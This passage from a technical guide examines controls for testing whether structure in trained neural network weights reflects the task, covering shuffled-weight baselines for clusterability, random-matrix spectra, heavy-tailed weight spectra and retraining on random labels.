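The Z-score doesn't have a limit of this kind. It is the trained network's n-cut minus the mean of the shuffles' n-cuts, divided by their standard deviation. But it measures how surprising a difference is, so a tiny difference can give an extreme Z-score if the shuffles' n-cuts hardly vary, as in the ImageNet results below.

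### Which networks were clusterable

The first experiments used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. An L1 or L2 penalty adds the absolute values or the squares of the weights to the loss. Pruning, in a second phase of training, removes small weights until 90% are zero. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. The results for MNIST, averaged over five runs, were:

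| Training | Trained n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

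Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the apparent gain came from sparsity, not from the arrangement of the surviving weights. Adding dropout produced the largest gap between networks and their shuffled copies, about 23 standard deviations. Even then, around 70% of a group's edge weight crossed its boundary, so these networks are far from being divided into separate modules.

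The two controls can disagree, as in the L1 rows. Without pruning, the n-cut was well below that of any untrained network, which suggests clusters, but randomly shuffling the same weights gave much lower n-cuts still. This is probably because the L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, and a random arrangement of these often isolates small groups of neurons.

All ten small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with an L2 penalty but no pruning were more clusterable than their shuffles, although the same penalty had made MLPs less clusterable relative to theirs. After pruning, none of the 40 small convolutional networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only when trained with both dropout and pruning.

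Filan and colleagues also tested six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 100 shuffles of each. Five had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, while one shuffle of the sixth, Inception-V3, had an equal or lower n-cut. ResNet-34's n-cut was 6.318, less than 1% below its shuffles' mean of 6.375, but its Z-score was about −57 because the shuffles' standard deviation was only about 0.001. ResNet-18's n-cut was 7% below its shuffles' mean, but its Z-score was only about −2. Comparisons of these networks should therefore report the size of the gap as well as the Z-score.

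### Whether the task causes the clusters

A task could plausibly produce clusters if it had parts that a network could compute separately. The study tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two squeezed pictures side by side. In the "same" version, both pictures belong to the same class, and that class is the correct answer. In the "different" version, the classes are random, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could solve the "different" version by processing each half separately and then combining the results.

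| Dataset | Same: trained / shuffled | Different: trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.04 / 10.10 | 9.87 / 10.31 |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.92 / 9.04 | 8.46 / 9.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.78 / 9.92 | 9.88 / 10.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.45 / 8.80 | 8.64 / 9.05 |

All 20 networks trained on the "different" task were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on the "same" task. The gap between trained and shuffled networks was also wider for the "different" task in each row. So the "different" task, which suits parallel processing, raised relative clusterability. It did not consistently raise absolute clusterability, because the n-cut fell on MNIST but rose on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap widened only because the shuffles' n-cuts rose more than the trained networks' did.

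This is some evidence that the task affects the arrangement of the weights, but the two versions differ in their inputs as well as their targets, since only one has matching halves. They also differ in difficulty. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was about 94% for "same" and 72% for "different".

Other attempts to produce clusters through the task had mixed results. Networks that learned 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms were very clusterable, with an n-cut of 8.01 after pruning, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues also expected a mixture of two datasets, one of digits to recognise and one of lines to count, to give lower n-cuts than either dataset alone, but the mixtures gave n-cuts between the two.

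The most informative experiments used images with random pixels and random labels, so there was no rule to learn. With 60,000 images, the networks stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about the same as those of untrained networks. After pruning, none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. So running the optimiser is not enough to produce clusters.

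With only 3,000 random images, networks could memorise the labels. All ten networks trained without dropout did so, and each had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffled copies. The average was 8.75 for the networks and 9.15 for the shuffled copies. That gap of 0.41 is slightly larger than the gaps for ordinary pruned networks on MNIST (0.30) and Fashion-MNIST (0.35). Dropout interfered with memorising, and only six of the ten networks trained with it had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

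Clusterability therefore seems to accompany a good fit to the training data, even when the targets are arbitrary. It is not good evidence that a task has separable parts or that the network found a general rule. Which neurons group together might still depend on the targets, but a single score for the whole network doesn't measure that.

Initial weights can also produce the pattern. In another of the study's experiments, before training, the researchers assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the rest. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, against 9.20 for the shuffles. This gap is nearly four times the largest in the MNIST results above, and accuracy did not fall. Shuffling removes both the arrangement present before training and whatever training added, so this control can't rule out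 the initial weights as a cause.

### When the measurement changes but the function does not

Many hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive number $c$, $\operatorname{ReLU}(cz)=c\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$. If a neuron has incoming weight $w$, bias $b$ (a constant that it adds to its input) and outgoing weight $v$, then

$$\frac{v}{c}\operatorname{ReLU}\big(c(wx+b)\big)=v\operatorname{ReLU}(wx+b).$$

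Multiplying the incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 therefore doesn't change the network's output for any input. But if both edge weights were 1, they become 10 and 0.1.

Rescaling a neuron can greatly change the n-cut. Consider a chain of an input, two ReLU neurons and an output, with three edges of weight 1. Splitting it in the middle gives two groups with a volume of 3 each and an n-cut of 1/3 + 1/3, or 0.67. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes the edges to 10, 0.1 and 1. The same split now has an n-cut of 0.1/20.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. By this measure the chain has become strongly clustered, although it computes exactly what it did before.

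*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a superseded version of the clusterability study, points out that multiplying every weight in the network by the same number doesn't change the n-cut. Rescaling one neuron at a time can still change it. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it moves the rescaled weights to other neurons, where they no longer cancel.

One way to deal with this is to choose a normal form, a standard scale for every hidden neuron, and convert each network to it before measuring it. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that rewards clusterability, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every step so that its incoming weights and bias, taken as one vector, had length $\sqrt2$. This kept training from satisfying the penalty by rescaling neurons. They don't describe doing this for their other measurements. For a shuffle test,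 the analyst should convert the trained network to normal form before shuffling it, then convert each shuffled copy again, since shuffling changes the lengths.

The other way is to use a measure that rescaling can't affect, such as the product $wv$ of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, where the factors of $c$ cancel. Either way, a quick check is to rescale some neurons at random and recompute $T$. If $T$ changes, it partly measures something unrelated to what the network computes.

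### Shuffles that preserve more

A full shuffle destroys several properties at once, so when a trained network differs from its shuffled copy, we can't tell which property mattered. More selective shuffles narrow this down. In pruned networks, for example, the clusters might come entirely from which connections survived. Filan and colleagues tested this by shuffling only the nonzero weights and leaving the zeros in place. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of surviving connections contributed. The trained networks were more clusterable than either kind of copy, so the sizes of the surviving weights also mattered.

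Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, applied shuffles from network science, where they are called null models. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to distinguish two classes of image. They used a measure of visual similarity to choose an easy and a hard pair of classes, which on MNIST were 0 and 7 (easy) and 7 and 9 (hard). They then shuffled the weights in seven ways and measured accuracy without retraining, across 100 trained networks. In the table, a source is a neuron or pixel that sends signals into a layer, and a target is a neuron that receives them.

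| Type | What it rearranges | Accuracy on the easy pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | All nonzero weights in the layer | Chance |
| B | Positive weights among positive positions, negative among negative | High |
| C | Weights within each source | Chance |
| D | Weights within each target | Chance |
| E | As C, but positive and negative separately | High |
| F | As D, but positive and negative separately | High |
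| G | Positive connections, keeping each neuron's number of them | Chance |

For the easy pair, only the three shuffles that leave every sign in place preserved accuracy. Type G, which keeps the number of positive and negative weights at each neuron but moves them, ruined the network's accuracy. Performance therefore depended on where the positive and negative weights were, and hardly at all on which of them were large. Sizes mattered much more for the hard pair, where type B lowered accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. Across all pairs of digits, the drop in accuracy from type B had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the drop from replacing every weight by its sign. Jankowski and colleagues propose using such drops to measure a task's difficulty.

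These results bear on clusterability because the n-cut is computed only from the sizes of the weights, and on an easy task the network may not need the arrangement of those sizes. If a pattern disappears under type B while accuracy stays high, the network probably doesn't need the pattern for that task. The usual comparison of n-cuts doesn't provide this evidence about functional use. This test may not carry over to larger models. In DistilBERT, a small language model, even a type A shuffle of a single layer left reasonable performance, which the study attributes to connections that carry signals around the shuffled layer.

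### How false positives arise

A shuffle that destroys too much structure will make almost any trained network look different from its shuffled copies. The edges of MNIST images are usually blank, and a weight from a pixel that is always zero receives no update from the data. Weights from the central pixels can therefore grow while those from the border stay near their initial values. A full shuffle spreads the large weights evenly over all the pixels, so a trained network could differ from its shuffled copies just because the image borders are blank. A type C shuffle keeps each pixel's weights together, which would remove this explanation. Blank borders can't explain the results for memorised random images, which have none, but they could still contribute to the results for real images.

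A network can beat all its shuffled copies without having learned its task. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the superseded 2020 study, used 4 groups and 320 shuffles. It also trained 20 networks for 1,000 passes on random images that they never learned. After pruning, four of them beat all 320 shuffles, whereas the null hypothesis predicts an average of 0.06 networks. The paper calls this result somewhat ambiguous. The test may have been statistically right, because the null hypothesis was probably false for those networks, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had learned something.

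The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues repeated their test on 40 pruned MLPs with 320 shuffles each, 37 networks beat all their shuffles with 4 groups, 40 with 7, 39 with 10, and none with 2. They reported all of these results, but someone who tried several settings and published only the best would have a misleading p-value. Ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Tests on the same network are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 5%. As with untrained networks, the same search has to be run on every shuffle, so that $T$ is always the best score over all ten settings.

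Rules for discarding networks need the same treatment. With L2 penalties, some trained networks had n-cuts near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected, and Filan and colleagues retrained until this stopped happening. Discarding these networks made it harder to find clusters, so it doesn't undermine their positive results. Retraining whenever the n-cut was too high would have produced positive results through selection alone.

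Adding shuffles until the result is significant also raises the false positive rate. Suppose an analyst makes 19 shuffles and claims success if the trained network beats all of them. Otherwise, the analyst makes 20 more and claims success if at most one of the 39 matches or beats the trained network. Each test alone has a false positive rate of exactly 5%. Both give a false positive 3.8% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is 5 + 5 − 3.8, or 6.2%. Testing again after adding more shuffles raises the rate further. Fixing the number of shuffles in advance avoids the problem.

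## Comparing a weight matrix's spectrum with random-matrix theory

Random-matrix theory gives a formula for the spectrum of a pure-noise matrix, so the null distribution of the spectrum doesn't have to be estimated by repeated shuffling. The theory also gives the minimum strength a real component needs to show up in the spectrum.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take an $N\times M$ matrix $W$ with $M\le N$, and suppose its entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/N$. Its Gram matrix, $W^\top W$, has $M$ eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values of $W$. In a large matrix with $M/N=\gamma$, these eigenvalues closely follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution,

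$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2(1\pm\sqrt\gamma)^2,$$

which is zero outside the range from $\lambda_-$ to $\lambda_+$. It makes no difference whether the entries are normal or uniform.

If $M/N=1/4$ and the variance is $1/N$, then $\sqrt\gamma=1/2$ and the eigenvalues fill the range from 0.25 to 2.25. The singular values therefore run from 0.5 to 1.5, so the matrix stretches some inputs three times as much as others without having any structure.

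To use the law as a control, an analyst estimates $\sigma^2$ from the initial weights, computes $\lambda_+$, and counts the outliers, which are the eigenvalues of the trained matrix that exceed $\lambda_+$. The eigenvalues inside the range form the bulk. The cutoff needs a small margin above $\lambda_+$ because the largest eigenvalue of a finite noise matrix varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for a 1,000 by 250 matrix. The control rules out the explanation that the outliers arose by chance in a random matrix of the same shape and scale.

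### How a real component can hide

Now add a rank-one component of strength $s$ to the noise, $s\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. A 2012 result on low-rank perturbations of random matrices, which *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) cites, gives the eigenvalue that separates from the bulk. With $\sigma^2=1$ it is

$$\lambda(s)=\frac{(1+s^2)(\gamma+s^2)}{s^2}=1+\gamma+s^2+\frac{\gamma}{s^2},\qquad\text{provided } s>\gamma^{1/4}.$$

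At $s=1$, this gives an eigenvalue of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, just outside the bulk. Without the noise, the component's eigenvalue would be $s^2=1$. As $s$ falls, the outlier moves towards the bulk and merges with it at $s=\gamma^{1/4}$, or about 0.71, where the formula reaches its minimum value, $\lambda_+$. At lower strengths, no eigenvalue separates from the bulk.

Even above the threshold, the top singular vector that an analyst interprets is a mixture of signal and noise. At $s=1$, the squared cosine between the top singular vector and the true direction is only 0.6 for $v$ and 0.375 for $u$.

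A weight matrix can contain a component that matters to the network even when the bulk of its spectrum looks perfectly random. Suppose $s=0.5$ in a 1,000 by 250 matrix. The component accounts for about 0.1% of the sum of the squared weights and produces no outlier. Yet an input of length one along $v$ produces an output of 0.5 along $u$, where the noise typically contributes about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. Training can tune the next layer to read direction $u$, but an analyst who sees only the spectrum doesn't know that this direction is special.

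The opposite error is also easy to make, because a slight drift in the average weight can produce an outlier by itself. If every weight in the same matrix rises by 0.002, about 6% of a typical weight, the change is a rank-one matrix of strength $0.002\times\sqrt{1000\times250}=1$, and an eigenvalue appears at 2.5. Shuffled copies have the same average, so they would have the same outlier, and comparing the matrix with them would reveal the error.

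### Trained image classifiers

Most singular values of the weight matrices in trained image classifiers still look random. *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* (2024) reports this for fully connected and convolutional networks, and finds significant deviations from randomness only at the largest singular values. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) describe the experiments in full in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and also analysed published ImageNet classifiers.

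The first comparison was with the Marchenko-Pastur curve, which fitted the bulk of the spectrum well even after training. The fit was good partly because the curve had been adjusted to the trained matrix, with its lower edge set to the smallest observed value and its upper edge and variance fitted.

The second comparison used the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, the singular values tend to repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. Across 22 layers, a statistical test never rejected the distribution of gaps that the theory predicts, and the lowest p-value was 0.16. However, a matrix can hardly fail this test. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, computed a related statistic for a small network before training, after training on real labels and after training on shuffled labels. It was 0.53 every time, although the spectra were very different.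 The gaps therefore seem to show that a matrix contains some noise, but not that it is mostly noise.

The third and most informative comparison tests whether the entries of the singular vectors follow a normal distribution, as they do in a random matrix. In most of the layers that Thamm and colleagues examined, the vectors with small and medium singular values fit this distribution, but those with the largest did not. They conclude that learned information may be concentrated in the largest singular values and their vectors.

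### Information without outliers

The 2024 study infers that deviations from random-matrix predictions indicate task-specific information, and that comparing a weight matrix's spectrum with those predictions can therefore locate what a network has learned. This inference depends on learned information normally causing deviations and on deviations normally coming from the task, neither of which holds in general.

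Thamm and colleagues give a counterexample to the first requirement. Suppose a network learns to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights are random, and ends up with exactly the same weights. Its matrices are entirely learned, but they agree perfectly with random-matrix theory.

They also found a milder version in practice when they trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 in different learning regimes. In the lazy regime, where weights barely move, the second hidden layer's spectrum was almost unchanged by training, and its singular vectors looked random. The network still classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Restoring the second hidden layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so most of the network's ability came from other layers, but training this layer had added about eight percentage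 points without visibly changing its spectrum.

To solve this, they suggest subtracting the initial weights, much as Zhong and Raghunathan did with fine-tuned models. In the lazy network, the difference had non-random singular vectors at the top of its spectrum. Anyone who has the initial weights should probably subtract them routinely.

### Outliers without a rule to learn

Loftus tested the second requirement by training a small network on MNIST, once with real labels and once with shuffled ones, each time until it fitted over 99% of its training labels. The table describes the first layer, whose spectrum has 512 eigenvalues. Effective rank measures how evenly the total is spread across the eigenvalues, and is 1 when they are all equal.

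| | Before training | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
| Eigenvalues above the bulk | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Distance from the best-fitting Marchenko-Pastur curve | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Effective rank | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The network trained on shuffled labels, which had no rule to learn, deviated far more from random-matrix theory. Part of the 76% could come from scale, because Loftus took the edge of the bulk from the initial weights, and a general increase in weight size would push eigenvalues past it. But the distance from the best-fitting curve, which allows for scale, also rose. An analyst who treated deviations as a measure of task-specific information would conclude that this network had learned more about digits.

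Loftus's explanation is that ten classes need only a few directions, while memorising arbitrary labels needs many. The 6.4% corresponds to 33 eigenvalues, about three per class. The explanation seems plausible for the number of outliers, but effective rank was lower for shuffled labels, which doesn't fit the idea that memorising spreads weight evenly over many directions. In the main fully connected layer of a convolutional network, effective rank was instead higher for shuffled labels (0.93) than for real ones (0.69). So the labels do affect the spectrum, but the direction of the effect depends on the layer and the measure.

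Outliers are therefore good evidence that training moved a layer's weights in a few consistent directions. Those directions could come from the inputs, the memorised labels or the optimiser.

### The dispute over heavy tails

In some trained matrices, the eigenvalues thin out gradually, with no clear edge between bulk and outliers. They may follow a power law, in which the density of large eigenvalues is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha=3$, a quarter as many eigenvalues exceed 20 as exceed 10, and with $\alpha=2$, half as many do.

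Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based a theory of why networks generalise on such tails, and they call it heavy-tailed self-regularisation. According to the theory, training builds up correlations among the weights, these correlations give the spectrum a heavy tail, and the tail tracks the quality of the model. In their data, well-trained networks had tail exponents between about 2 and 4. The idea has practical appeal because it would let anyone judge a released model from its weights, without training or test data.

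It is unclear whether most of these tails are power laws. Thamm and colleagues tested eight layers and rejected a power law in six. The estimated exponent also depends on where the tail is assumed to start. Loftus got values from 1.47 to 1.87 for one typical network by moving that point. An exponent can still be a useful summary of a spectrum's shape, but it isn't a constant that the network has learned.

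*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives two possible causes of the heavy tails in the spectrum. Individual weights could have a heavy-tailed distribution, or the weights could be strongly correlated. Shuffling the weights can tell these apart. If the tail disappears, it came from the correlations, but shuffling doesn't show what caused them.

### A statistical account of why spectra predict quality

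In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), including Mahoney, try to justify the claim more rigorously. They start from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets when the network's features are kept fixed and the weights of its final layer are drawn at random. Good features make this probability high. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, so a lower free energy is better.

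Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that if the final layer fits the targets exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so, its weights are enough to compare models trained on the same data. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of the final layer's Gram matrix, then for the best choice of a scale parameter the free energy is

$$F=\text{constant}+\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i}.$$

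For eigenvalues of 1 and 4, the means are 2.5 and 2, so the second term is about 0.11. The term is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal. A completely flat spectrum therefore gets the best score on this form of the measure, and a heavy tail doesn't in itself improve the score.

In language models, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach an absolute value of 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither correlation is significant, though Wilson and colleagues call them strong evidence. The models in each family also differ in size, so anything that changes steadily with size would correlate with accuracy.

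There are many more image classifiers, and the next table gives rank correlations with their accuracy on ImageNet. The theory predicts negative correlations for both the free energy and $\alpha$. The last column is for the sum of the squared weights, an older measure from the same line of work.

| Image classifiers | Free energy | Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.88 |
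| Current models, without dropout or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Models with dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The free energy does well in the second row, but that row includes only the models left after excluding two groups for which it fails. The exponent does badly in every row, and its correlation has the wrong sign in three of the four. Wilson and colleagues themselves call it a poor predictor. Among ResNets, the correlation for squared weights went from −1.00 in the older versions to +0.50 in the current ones. These networks have the same kind of architecture and the same task, so the most likely reason for the reversal is a change in how their developers trained them.

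Wilson and colleagues connect free energy with heavy tails using a family of spectra from *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025). The family has two parameters, $\kappa$ and $\beta$, and raising $\kappa$ or lowering $\beta$ makes the tail heavier. They prove that, for a given $\kappa$ and a smallest eigenvalue near zero, the free energy has a single minimum at some ratio $\kappa/\beta$, so a tail can be too heavy as well as too light. When they trained ResNets on small photographs, test error was lowest when the ratio reached the predicted optimum.

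That last result is weaker than it looks. The predicted optimum depends on the scale parameter, which they calculated from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. With this choice, their formulas put the optimum at that epoch, whatever the data. When they recalculated the parameter at every epoch, the correlations for these networks were very poor. They acknowledge that they had to tune it afterwards. Their results for Pythia during training don't have this problem, since the correlations held with either method.

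The most useful result for judging where heavy tails come from is in an appendix, where Wilson and colleagues report training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted training labels. The heavy-tailed family still fitted the weights very well, and the free energy still correlated with the test error (0.819). A heavy tail of this kind therefore doesn't require a learnable relation between images and labels.

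### Heavy tails from large optimiser steps

The optimiser can control how fast a heavy tail forms. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the whole dataset at every step, which removed the noise from small random batches, a popular explanation for heavy tails. The labels still contained some noise. The network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons. The inputs were random and the targets depended on a single direction in the inputs, so the ideal structure was known in advance.

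They compared plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1 and the signs of the changes form a rank-one pattern, the update's largest singular value is $0.1\times\sqrt{1500\times1000}$, or about 122. The initial matrix's largest singular value is about 70, so an outlier appears after one step. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of around 2,000 to produce an outlier in one step.

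Further steps spread this outlier into the bulk until the spectrum had a heavy tail. With Adam on the same task each time, this took 10 steps at a learning rate of 1, 10,000 at 0.1 and about a million at 0.01. Kothapalli and colleagues also found heavy tails after 10 full-batch steps in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, and note that the tails can appear long before the training loss is low.

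With Adam, heavier tails were associated with lower test error at learning rates between 0.01 and 1, where the tail exponent was between 2 and 2.5. Learning rates above 100 produced the heaviest tails, with exponents below 1.8, but did not improve the test error.

Liu (2026) extended this work to 330 runs in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*. Adam and a variant with weak weight decay produced heavy tails at similar speeds. Plain gradient descent and a version that uses only the sign of the gradient did not produce them at the settings tested. Kothapalli and colleagues, who include Liu, had reported heavy tails from plain gradient descent. The difference may come from Liu's stricter criterion, which requires four measures to agree. Liu also found that test error did not fall steadily as tails became heavier.

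The tails can still depend on the task. In the experiments of Kothapalli and colleagues, the first outlier tended to point along the direction that determined the targets, and the tail grew out of that outlier. The task can supply the direction while the optimiser determines whether and how quickly a tail develops.

### Varying the labels and the training settings separately

Comparisons between published models mix the effects of data, size and training method. Loftus separated some of these effects in two experiments on MNIST. In the first, Loftus kept the network and its settings the same and raised the share of randomly assigned training labels from 0 to 100% in 21 steps, with three runs at each. In the second, all labels were correct, and Loftus ran each of 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay three times.

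Loftus then tried to predict accuracy on new images from the tail exponent of one middle layer, and scored each prediction on a case left out of the fit. The exponent explained 98.4% of the variance in accuracy when the labels varied. When the settings varied, it explained only 16.7%, and the overall size of the weights explained slightly more, 21.9%.

Accuracy varied much less in the second experiment (from 91.1 to 98.6%), which makes prediction harder. Loftus reports that predictions were also poor on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 78.8%. The networks were small, and the first result may be slightly inflated because the layer had already stood out as the best predictor in an earlier experiment with six noise levels. Still, the difference between the two results is large enough that these problems probably don't explain it.

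In the first experiment, wrong labels both lowered accuracy and changed the spectrum, which is enough to produce a near-perfect correlation even if the tail has no effect on accuracy. Loftus therefore recommends using the exponent to detect bad labels. After calibration on artificial errors, the exponent could be used to estimate the rate of real human labelling errors in CIFAR-10 to within 3 percentage points when about 9% of labels were wrong, and to within 9 points when about 40% were.

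### From predicting quality to implementing the task

Even if someone found a measure of tails that reliably ranked models, it wouldn't show that the tail of a particular matrix carries out the task. ImageNet classifiers all have the same task, so differences between their tails must come from something else, such as size or training method, which may affect accuracy independently of the tails.

The singular values of a matrix also leave out the directions of the inputs it responds to and of the outputs it produces. Multiplying a trained matrix on both sides by random rotations keeps every singular value, and therefore the spectrum's tail, but would almost certainly ruin the network. So two networks can have identical spectra even if only one can do the task.

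The converse is true as well. Liu considers a network of two matrices, $A$ and then $B$, with no other function between them. For any invertible matrix $S$,

$$(BS^{-1})(SA)=BA,$$

so replacing $A$ with $SA$ and $B$ with $BS^{-1}$ changes nothing about the network's outputs, but can give the first matrix almost any spectrum. In ReLU networks, the freedom to rescale individual neurons has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The same function can therefore come with a heavy tail or without one.

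Stronger evidence would have to concern the directions of the singular vectors. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on the outputs of a teacher that depended on only a few directions in the input space. After training, the space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors, which made up the heavy tail, aligned with the teacher's directions, so the tail did contain task structure. The researchers could check this because they had chosen the teacher's directions. For a photograph classifier, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so showing that a tail reflects the task requires retraining on changed targets.

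## Retraining on random labels or a changed target

Comparisons with untrained networks, shuffled weights and random-matrix theory can't rule out the inputs or the training procedure as the cause of a structure. Retraining the network on random labels keeps both the same and removes only the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the structure still forms, the task isn't needed to produce it.

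### Running the control

1. Keep the inputs, architecture, optimiser, batch size and weight decay, and draw the initial weights by the same recipe.
2. Shuffle the labels among the training examples, which preserves the number of examples in each class.
3. Keep each example's random label fixed for the whole run. If the labels change at every pass through the data, the network has nothing to memorise and learns little more than the average label.
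4. Switch off data augmentation (training on altered copies of each input) in both networks. If a photograph and its mirror image share a random label, the labels carry the information that mirroring doesn't matter. Maennel and colleagues leave augmentation out for this kind of reason.
5. Compute $T$ for both networks, then repeat with new random labels and new initial weights.

The same formula for $\hat p$ applies, so getting $\hat p$ down to 0.05 takes at least 19 control runs, which is practical only for fairly small networks.

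Random labels leave the network no rule to learn, so they can't show whether a structure depends on the intended rule or on having any rule at all. Changing the target helps distinguish these cases. The inputs stay the same, but the network learns a different rule, ideally one that is about as hard. For example, a classifier of animal photographs could learn to name the background instead of the species. If a structure forms under both rules but not under random labels, it needs something learnable, but it isn't evidence about species in particular. Both controls need labels separate from the inputs, which next-token prediction doesn't provide.

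### What to match

Networks usually take longer to fit random labels than real ones, so the two networks can't be matched on both number of training steps and training loss. Matching on either one has its own problem.

| What the networks have in common | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | The control may have barely started to fit its labels, so a structure that forms late in any training run will seem to need the task |
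| Training loss | The control has had more updates and more weight decay, so structure due to long training will be stronger in it |
| Weight norm | The networks may still be at different stages of training |

Suppose weight decay lowers the rank of a matrix a little at every step, whatever the labels. Comparing the original network and the control after equal numbers of steps correctly shows no difference in rank. If they are compared at equal loss instead, and the control needs five times as many steps to reach that loss, the control will have a lower rank and the task will wrongly seem to have raised the rank. But some structure appears only once a network fits its labels well, as the clusters did in Filan and colleagues' memorising networks. For such structure, equal loss is the right basis for comparison, because after equal numbers of steps the control would fit its labels less well.

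Matching the loss isn't always possible. A model with two weights can't fit 1,000 random labels however long it trains.

The usual loss for classifiers tends to enlarge the weights, and larger weights change how fast further training proceeds. Maennel and colleagues therefore rescale each layer to match the norm it had before training. They don't rescale ResNet18, because it isn't obvious how to do so without changing its predictions.

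Researchers who save checkpoints don't have to choose whether to match the two networks on steps, loss or norm. They can plot $T$ against each of these for both networks, and a gap that appears in all three plots probably doesn't come from the matching.

### What random labels do in linear regression

Linear regression shows how inputs alone can shape weights, and why the stage of training matters so much. Let a model with weights $w$ predict a number from an input $x$ as $w\cdot x$. The weights start at zero, the inputs have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_x$, and each step uses all $N$ examples. If the loss is half the mean squared error and $\mu$ is the learning rate, gradient descent gives

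$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\mu(\Sigma_x w_t-c),\qquad c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i .$$

The labels $y_i$ enter only through $c$, an average of the inputs weighted by their labels. If the labels are random, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then $c$ has mean zero and covariance $(s^2/N)\,\Sigma_x$, so $c$ varies most in the directions where the inputs vary most.

The update acts separately along each eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda$, the weight after $t$ steps is $c$'s component multiplied by $(1-(1-\mu\lambda)^t)/\lambda$, so its variance is

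$$\operatorname{Var}(w_t)=\frac{s^2}{N}\cdot\frac{\big(1-(1-\mu\lambda)^t\big)^2}{\lambda}.$$

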